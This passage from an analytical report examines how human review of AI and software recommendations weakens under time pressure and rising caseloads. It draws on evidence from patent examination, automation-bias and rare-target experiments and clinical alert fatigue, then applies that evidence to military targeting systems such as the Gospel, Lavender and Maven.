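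Hiring is harder for institutions that rely on volunteers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models academic reviewers who give their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. Once technology passes a certain point, the total time they offer can shrink, even if the editor assigns their work optimally. Paid caseworkers are less likely to withdraw, though they can resign. Tools that speed up checking don't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, AI assistance shortens review only if the capacity it frees and the papers it screens out together outweigh the added work of reviewing the extra submissions that result from easier writing.

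Even steady hiring fails if the workload compounds. Naito considers a load that grows by a fraction *g* each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, *a* times its starting level. If the institution begins with *s* times the capacity it needs, its spare capacity runs out after *t* years, where

$$(1+g)^t = s\,(1+at)$$

Compound growth eventually overtakes any steady addition, so *t* is always finite. For example, suppose an institution starts with twice the capacity it needs and each year adds reviewers equal to 15% of its original staff. If its load grows by 30% a year, it runs short in less than five years. With no regular hiring, a one-off doubling of capacity delays the shortage by 2.6 years at that growth rate, and a permanent 95% cut in load delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore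 proposes limiting the load that enters review.

Submissions to some institutions have risen sharply. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a journal whose submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT. Naito cites Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The result depends on whether growth continues to compound, and neither figure shows that it will.

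The result also applies only where anyone can submit work for review, as with patents, court filings and academic papers. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the institution controls the caseload, and better supervision may keep up with it. The benefits agency has similar control. Its queue grew from 200 to 1,000 because a manager lowered the threshold, and the manager can raise it again.

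## How does human review change with more cases and less time?

The calculations for the benefits agency used invented figures for the share of false positives a caseworker catches: 75% in six minutes and 20% in 72 seconds. Research on real reviewers confirms that rushing makes checking worse, but how much worse depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong and how hard its mistakes are to spot.

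### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Some of the best evidence on review time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners review inventors' applications rather than software recommendations. An examiner searches the *prior art* (earlier patents and publications) and decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. US law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who can't give a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent.

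The office allots hours to each application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts the allotment by 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner has 45.1 hours per application at the junior grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the allotment falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 over the same grades.

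Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, treated these promotions as a natural experiment. Their data covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications decided or abandoned between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's record before and after promotion, so a lenient temperament could not explain a change. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners were unlikely to have received better ones.

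As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and the hours allowed fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the sample and on how the analysis adjusts for experience. The average grant rate for all applications was 68%. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion, then drifted down while the examiner stayed at that grade, perhaps because people learn to work within the new limit. Frakes and Wasserman therefore suggest phasing in each cut in hours over a year.

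Promoted examiners also cut back on the slowest work. Rejections for obviousness, which usually require an examiner to piece together several earlier documents, fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of all rejections. The share of references in granted patents found by the examiner rather than the applicant also fell, by 4 percentage points, which is a crude sign of less searching.

### The quality of the extra patents

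A higher grant rate would be an improvement if junior examiners had been rejecting good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman judged patent quality by whether owners later paid to renew their patents and how often later patents cited them. If average renewal and citation rates fall as examiners grant more, the added patents are probably worse than the rest. Owners were 21 points less likely to renew a patent after four years if a GS-14 examiner had granted it than if a GS-7 examiner had, and 42 points less likely after eight years. Citations fell much less, and only from GS-11 upwards.

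The fall in renewals is too large to come from the extra patents alone. The estimates imply a grant rate of about 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so the extra patents make up roughly a quarter of those granted at GS-14. Even if owners had abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would have dropped by about 26 points at most. Renewal is also a commercial decision, and an owner may drop a valid patent on a product that nobody buys.

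In a later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) used a better test, comparing US decisions on drug patents with European ones. Drug companies almost always apply for the same patent in Europe, where the legal standards are similar and examiners have a reputation for thoroughness. If the European office refuses an application that the US office granted, the American examiner may well have made a mistake. The study looked at "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or whether patients swallow it or rub it on. After an examiner's promotion, the share of these patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. There was no such effect for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check because a chemical structure clearly defines the invention. This difference is what we would expect if lack of time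 caused the drop.

The main rival explanation is that examiners grant more patents after a promotion because they are supervised less. A senior examiner reviews junior colleagues' decisions, but a promotion within GS-13 lets examiners sign some decisions alone, and at GS-14 they sign everything alone. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which leave formal supervision unchanged, and that the rejections that take the most time declined the most. Supervisors would also have had to relax at each promotion and then slowly become stricter again to produce the pattern within grades. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally become less strict as an examiner is promoted.

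In 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone, which helps to separate the effect of time from that of supervision. Frakes and Wasserman compared the two years before the change with the two years after. The share of secondary drug patents that the European office also allowed rose by 9 or 10 percentage points. The comparison has no control group and covers only 520 patents, so chance or some other change could account for the rise. Still, a rise is what we would expect if time matters, and supervision can't easily explain it.

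Examiners who ran short of time approved more applications because an application is approved unless the examiner finds a fault. A benefits agency would have the same problem if its software stopped payments unless a caseworker objected. If payments continued until a caseworker wrote up the evidence, a shortage of time would more likely lead to missed fraud. An agency can therefore partly choose which mistakes its hurried reviewers will make.

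### Relying on the machine's suggestion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. It is hard to measure because a person who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in front of them. They counted automation bias only when wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. This happened at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies had reported. Overall, the AI improved the experts' estimates.

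Experts had a time limit on half of the images. Under the limit, they did not follow bad advice more often, but the errors they made when they followed it were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a clearer effect of haste among members of the public. Participants played doctor to sick aliens, choosing a medicine by applying a set of rules to a list of symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The researchers created time pressure with on-screen countdown clocks, including one that suggested 60 seconds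 per puzzle.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Their reliance on bad advice did not rise significantly with the clocks. But people who had worked with the clocks kept up much the same speed after the clocks were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes either with or without clocks. Over-reliance here means the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that participants gave as their own answer, and an inferior medicine counts as half correct in the accuracy score.

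| | Over-reliance, no clock | Over-reliance, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 77% | 74% |
| Advice shown after an answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 79% | 76% |
| No advice | – | – | 86 | 44 | 66% | 51% |

Hurried people who saw the AI's advice first went along with most of its mistakes, but they still scored far better than hurried people without advice. Someone short of time can therefore rely too much on an AI and still be better off with it. Some of the extra agreement may be coincidence, since people in a hurry make more mistakes of their own, and a few of these will match the AI's.

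Answering before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle under time pressure and limited the rise in over-reliance, but it did not make answers significantly more accurate overall. Answering first seemed to help the half of participants who relied most on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

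The results were similarly mixed for people checking legal documents in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice.

A benefits agency would find it hard to copy the version in which people answer first. It could hide the software's score until the caseworker had recorded an opinion, but the caseworker would still know that the software had suggested this person, because that is how everyone gets into the queue.

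### Better software and harder mistakes

More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be the hardest for a person to see. Face recognition is a good test case. The software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. At a strict threshold, it confuses only strangers who look very much alike.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, collected pairs of different people whom one of four commercial algorithms would have matched, and showed the pairs to 801 volunteers untrained in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person, with no time limit and no information about the algorithm's decision.

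At the loosest settings, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest settings, between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. The untrained volunteers still caught about 80% of the hardest errors, even though the researchers had chosen the most similar pairs in each range. The researchers write at one point that detection rates fell by more than half, but their figures show a fall from 91.5% to 79%, while the share of errors missed more than doubled.

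The volunteers' catch rate was partly due to their readiness to answer "different". They also failed to recognise a third of the genuine matches. Three-quarters of the pairs they saw showed different people, which may have encouraged that answer.

A stricter setting produces far fewer false matches, so the fact that they are harder for reviewers to catch is not a reason to prefer a looser one. In a million comparisons between different people, software that makes one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and software that makes one in 100,000 produces 10. If reviewers accept 8.5% of the 1,000 and 21% of the 10, about 85 false matches get through at the looser setting and about 2 at the stricter one. But the share of false matches that reviewers catch at one setting may not hold at another.

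The share of false matches that volunteers accepted also varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A buyer who intends to rely on human review could test for this before choosing software.

### Mistakes that are missed because they are rare

People are more likely to overlook something if it seldom appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it was in 50% of the images, and 30% of the time when it was in 1%.

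Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible causes. Let *H* be the share of real targets that a person reports and *F* the share of empty images in which the person wrongly reports one. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *d′* measures how well the person can tell targets from non-targets and *c* how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. Take someone with a *d′* of 2. If *c* is 0, this person misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms on 16% of empty images. If *c* rises to 0.5, misses go up to 31% and false alarms go down to 7%, although the person's eyesight and skill are the same.

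*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell a target from a harmless object (*d′* did not reliably change), but they wanted more evidence before reporting one (*c* rose sharply). This is sensible if the only goal is to be right as often as possible, since most doubtful cases will turn out to be nothing. But it is dangerous if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase.

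The effect may be larger in laboratory studies than at work. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether it was right, and few workplaces can give reviewers feedback that quickly. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, possibly because researchers published the striking results and left out the rest. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute most of the misses to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they are right, a break may help more than a reminder of what is at stake.

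A caseworker has to find the false positives, which become rarer as the software improves. At 80% precision, one candidate in five is a false positive, and at 95%, one in twenty. A caseworker who has just accepted thirty people in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be a real case too, and may demand strong evidence before rejecting it. This is an extrapolation from picture-search tasks. In the closest experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, people compared pairs of faces and missed rare mismatches more often only if they got feedback.

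Organisations often ask several people to judge the same case and take a majority vote. This can make matters worse. If each person is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At 40%, for example, it is about 35%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this in data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and majorities of seven missed more.

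Epping and colleagues then tried some remedies on a working platform where people label medical images for prize money. Of the images that 290 participants had to label, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in *planted cases*, images with a known answer, and told participants after each one whether they had been right. When 20% of the planted cases were cancerous, participants missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images. When half of the planted cases were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The best results with the 20% mix came from asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, averaging nine people's answers and correcting them statistically against the planted cases. The pooled answers missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of noncancerous ones.

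### Warnings that are usually wrong

If most candidates are false positives, reviewers may get used to rejecting them and reject real cases too. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which warns a doctor when a new drug might react badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can override the warning. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events and improve patient safety*, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts in different health systems, with a median of 87%.

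The same review describes a large teaching hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later inspection found that 92% of them had no clinical significance. In a typical admission, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have correctly dismissed about 44 and missed about four significant ones. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, cutting the number of alerts by 75%.

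*Alert fatigue* is the loss of attention caused by too many warnings, especially false ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also overlook true ones. Some evidence suggests that volume itself matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and described themselves as less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the paper cautions that this result rests partly on nurses' own accounts and compares different people at a single point in time. Busier wards might both produce more alerts and tire nurses more.

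A high override rate does not prove fatigue, however. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one or because the patient is a known exception. Figures in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggest that clinicians can be quite selective. They accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) warning that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller unsafe. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of earlier use of such drugs, but only 4% of the rest (37 of 949). Clinicians dismissing alerts unread would not have produced that difference, but the difference doesn't show that their overrides were right.

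A high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, since the list may be excellent or the caseworker may be approving names without reading them.

### Professionals and people in experiments

Participants in the alien experiments earned $7 and competed for a $3 bonus, and their bad choices harmed no patients. A doctor or caseworker can do serious harm and may be held accountable for it. Professionals also know things that are not on the screen, and can often ask a colleague or look for more evidence. They might therefore resist bad advice better, and the more experienced pathologists did rely less on the AI.

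Responsibility doesn't seem to remove the problems, though. Patent examiners, whose decisions have legal force, still granted more patents when they had less time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

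Responsibility might encourage people to agree with the machine. If a caseworker clears someone the software flagged and that person turns out to be a fraudster, the caseworker's name is on the decision, whereas a caseworker who wrongly accepts a flag can point to the score. The experiments with puzzles and photographs leave out this pressure, along with quotas and years of repetition. Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after only five minutes under time pressure, so a caseworker who has spent a year under a quota may not slow down when a manager abolishes it.

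Laboratory tasks are most useful for comparing designs, such as showing advice before or after a person's own answer, because the researcher can hold everything else constant. They are a poor guide to the share of false positives that the benefits agency's caseworkers would catch at a given pace, because that depends on the cases and the staff. Extrapolating to much shorter reviews is even riskier. Patent examiners had at least ten hours per application, and the hurried puzzle-solvers had about 40 seconds with all the facts in front of them, whereas press reports from Gaza describe officers approving human targets in about 20 seconds.

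## What is known about target counts and human review in war?

The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous Israeli intelligence officer, who was describing a personal habit. Other evidence on AI and human review in war is also limited, and consists mostly of soldiers' accounts, exercise results that armies chose to publish, and outside groups' counts of strikes and deaths. Militaries rarely publish the records that would show how often reviewers were right.

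### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is software that recommends targets in Gaza to the Israeli army, including the homes of people it suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call described it in their investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, about eight weeks into the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The reporters anonymously interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services, and also used Palestinian testimony and official statements.

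The best-known number comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, who told the news site Ynet that an AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during an 11-day operation in May 2021. In the past, he said, the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. The army set up the centre in 2019 to speed up this work. One person who worked there told +972 that staff followed a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". A former intelligence officer said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality", and that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

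Kochavi's comparison makes the change look larger than it was. In 2014, five years before the centre existed, Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days, so 50 targets a year can't have been the army's limit in wartime. The strike totals that +972 Magazine collected are a better guide to the change.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
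| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The target centre was already running in 2021, but the number of strikes per day that year was within the range of earlier operations. The daily number roughly tripled in 2023. Part of the reason may be that the army no longer ran out of targets. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021, after a few weeks or less at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had nothing of military value left to hit.

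But the army also changed its rules in 2023. Sources said that commanders accepted many more civilian deaths than before, and that the army began to mark the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had not regularly done. By the army's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said that the main purpose of such strikes was to put pressure on Hamas by shocking civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said that every strike had a legitimate military target. The army could have made these decisions about acceptable targets without AI, so the number of people killed alone does not show the effect of the Gospel's speed.

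A senior officer told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. This gives an army less reason to rush its reviews, because if an analyst rejects a doubtful building, the air force can strike another one on the list. A longer list is useful mainly because it lets commanders be more selective. There is more reason to hurry when a target will soon move, as a rocket crew might.

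The army does not dispute that the Gospel is fast. In a statement on 2 November 2023, it said automatic tools "produce targets at a fast pace" while improving the accuracy and quality of intelligence, and quoted a senior official who spoke of "minimal damage to non-combatants". The army and the sources disagree about quality, but neither gives figures that would help settle the disagreement, such as the share of recommended targets that analysts rejected. The number of targets struck is also only a measure of performance. Two weeks into the war, when the strike count was already very high, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military arm did not appear to have suffered significant harm.

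### Lavender

For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to check why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer described people in this role as a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. Abraham also reported that officers were under pressure to bring more targets.

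Abraham begins with a 2021 book written, according to the article, by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book presents AI as a way to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving new targets. That phrase treats the time people spend on approval as a delay, but approval can equally be the only point at which somebody notices a mistake.

The army measured Lavender's accuracy at least once. According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that the system had correctly linked about 90% of them to Hamas. The army then authorised wide use of Lavender. The 90% figure is an estimate of precision, in the sense used for the benefits agency, and is higher than the 80% for the agency's short list. If it held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. However, the staff could compare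 Lavender's results only with what the army already believed about each person, which may itself have been mistaken.

The reported 20-second check could have caught very few of those errors. It would remove women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from a man with a similar name or similar contacts. Among men on the list, it would catch almost no errors, so precision would be almost the same after review as before.

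A rough calculation shows how much time better checks would have taken. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At six minutes each they take 3,700 hours, or about a week's work for 100 officers. At two hours each they take 74,000 hours, or more than four months for the same 100 officers. An army at war might reasonably say that it didn't have time for two-hour reviews. Six minutes is still very little time to decide whether to kill someone, but reviews of that length are much harder to dismiss as impractical.

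The 90% figure also measures only whether Lavender's candidates belong to Hamas, which is one of the questions a reviewer has to ask. A strike on a correctly identified member can still be a bad decision, because the person may be away from home when the bomb falls, or at home with ten relatives. Five of the sources for the Gospel investigation said that each target file gives the number of civilians likely to die. One said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer.

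The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack.

The army's reply doesn't refute the officers' accounts. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it, and a database that is not formally a list of approved targets can work as one if nobody rejects the names. But six officers' accounts can't establish what was normal across a large army, and the six may have spoken to a reporter because they disliked what they saw. Review logs would help, since they could show how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

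### Maven's exercises

The United States has published more about its own targeting software, though most of it concerns speed. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the battlefield, starting with software that finds objects in drone video. The project's main product today is the Maven Smart System, a map-based program in which staff can view what the software has found, compare available weapons and order a strike. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) describes a demonstration that the reporter Katrina Manson saw. Yellow boxes marked points of interest, and blue boxes marked what not to hit, such as schools, hospitals and friendly forces.

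The most widely quoted result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. It matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in American history. The comparison shows a large saving of labour, but it does not measure how many of either cell's targets were right.

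Army leaders hope to go further and reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. They count decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. This is a better measure than the number of approvals because rejecting a false positive adds as much to the total as accepting it, so analysts have no incentive to approve it. The measure still rewards haste unless someone also checks that the decisions are high-quality.

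If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, the same as the hurried caseworker with the long list. If two people had to agree on every decision, each would have 36 seconds. Both figures assume a staff of 20, but Probasco describes the goal as one for firing units in general, so more people might share the work.

An average can also hide large differences between cases. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the corps, describes a January 2023 exercise in which staff completed the separate review for sensitive targets within two hours. Analysts also compare what the software detects with lists and standards that the commander has approved in advance. These rules could let them dismiss most detections in seconds and spend more time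 on the difficult ones, in which case the 72-second average would poorly describe how they worked.

According to Chabrier-Montijo, the corps has held exercises called "1,000 Decisions an hour", which are designed to stress analysts by feeding thousands of detections into one area. Analysts accept or reject the software's detections. The Army Research Lab and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, use the results to improve later models.

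This is close to an ideal test of reviewers. On a training range, the organisers can know what every object is, and they control how fast the detections arrive. They could plant false detections and plot the share that analysts catch at 100, 500 and 1,000 decisions an hour. That share was the number that mattered most in the benefits agency's calculation, and the test would measure it for soldiers. Chabrier-Montijo mentions only using the results to improve the software, which carries its own risk. If a hurried analyst accepts a farm lorry as a rocket launcher, the model may learn to classify such lorries as rocket launchers.

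The emphasis on speed may be partly due to how leaders judged progress. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, assessed it by "the efficiency of targeting". This was better than the alternative of checking whether developers had delivered each piece of software on schedule, because software can be on time and still be useless. It also left developers free to change direction when something did not work. For instance, soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse in certain weather could work with the developers to improve it. The exercises therefore paid some attention to errors, even if efficiency was the main measure.

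### How accurate was Maven?

Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported in February 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Experts told her that Maven's accuracy could fall to 30% in snow or cloud, or when the system was searching for a new type of object. She also reported for Bloomberg that a targeting officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each approval instead of two minutes.

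These numbers are old. The system went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months while the United States used it to help Ukraine in 2022, and the Pentagon has since added large language models. The numbers are useful mainly because they are among the few public figures on accuracy.

The army still had a reason to keep the software, which can look at far more images than people can. An executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its satellites' images. If people can look at only one image in a hundred, they will find fewer than one in a hundred of the tanks, even if they recognise 84% of those they see. Software that recognises only 60% but looks at every image will find 60 in a hundred, so its recall is far higher even though it is worse at judging any one image.

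The difficulty of the reviewer's job depends on the number of false alarms, which the 60% figure may not reflect. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 100,000 other vehicles, and a system finds 60 of the tanks but also wrongly marks one in every 200 of the other vehicles. The reviewer gets 560 candidates, about 11% of which are tanks. If a second system finds the same 60 tanks but wrongly marks only one in 20,000 of the other vehicles, the reviewer gets 65 candidates, 60 of which are tanks. Both systems find 60% of the tanks, but 45 seconds per candidate might be dangerously short for the first system even if it is adequate for the second.

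Recognising an object correctly is also different from deciding correctly what to do about it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who was being driven home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and the two friends with him died. He says they were civilians. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

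If Barakat is right, an accuracy test would not have recorded a mistake by the software, because there really was a vehicle. During the raid, and probably with very little time, the people in charge had to judge whether it was a threat. Higher detection accuracy would not have helped them make that judgment, and better recall gave them one more vehicle to judge.

### The claim that speed costs no judgement

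*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, claims that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because the system gives everyone the same live picture of the battlefield and lets people check the labels that the AI applies.

Most of the figures in the article concern scale and speed. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later. It drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Staff can now do in one system what used to take eight or nine, and the article repeats the comparison of 20 people with 2,000. None of these figures measures accuracy or error, and the fact that people check the AI's labels does not show how many wrong labels they catch.

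One figure bears indirectly on judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such technology, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, it is a good argument for the claim, because software that did all the gathering could cut a 100-minute job to three minutes without reducing the time spent on analysis. It could even leave more time for analysis.

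Whether the argument holds depends on the size of the speed-up. According to CSIS, the number of targets the United States could strike in a day increased tenfold. If the same staff did ten times the work, the job would take ten minutes, which is ample time for three minutes of analysis. But the article also cites an unnamed official who credited large language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. If the two increases multiply, the job would take two minutes, and staff would have to cut at least a third of the analysis unless more people or the software took it over. Cukor's percentages were an offhand estimate, so this limit is only rough. An organisation can speed up its work without weakening review only while there is still data-gathering time to cut.

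Manson, who has also written a book on the project, thinks something like this is happening. According to GZERO Media (2026), she says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to verify or cross-check targets is quietly eroding. This is a well-informed reporter's judgement, not a measurement, and the opposite claim by CSIS is also a judgement.

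The army has occasionally claimed better accuracy too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported after an early Scarlet Dragon exercise that AI had cut some decisions from as long as five hours to one "while also improving accuracy". This is quite possible, particularly if people had previously copied coordinates by hand between systems that did not communicate. But an hour is much longer than 72 seconds, so an improvement at that pace is little evidence about the later goal.

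The Pentagon has gone ahead with Maven without settling the matter in public. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line to maintain what he called a "data-driven decision advantage". CSIS notes that a year earlier the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the Pentagon had neither set concrete goals for the wider command system that Maven serves nor tracked progress towards them.

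### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but this figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work at once and staff can prepare targets long before a war begins.

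One American strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, based on accounts from US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

These three causes would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, the file was wrong before any reviewer opened it. Maven's blue boxes can protect a school only if somebody has recorded that the building is a school. A reviewer with more time might have looked for a recent picture, but rereading the old file for an hour would not have helped. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the necessary information was available, but people did not pass it on or respond to it properly. Only the third cause,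 reliance on AI, is directly about how reviewers treat a machine's suggestion, and it can occur even when they have plenty of time.

Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The system reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

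Palantir may be right about its software, which quite possibly worked as designed on bad data. Amodei's point about the final decision is relevant to who was responsible. It does not establish whether that person had the time and information to make a good decision, since the officer who habitually took 20 seconds to decide was also a human making the final decision.

The public evidence does not show that the pace of the campaign caused the deaths in Minab. To show that, investigators would have to establish when the school became a target, how much time the people who approved it had, and whether a slower process would have found what they missed. Neither one terrible error nor the number of targets struck is enough to work out the error rate. If two targeting processes each led to 1,000 strikes, one that was right 99.9% of the time would be expected to make about one mistake, while one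 that was right 90% of the time would make about 100, many of which might never become known outside Iran.

### Somalia before and after Maven

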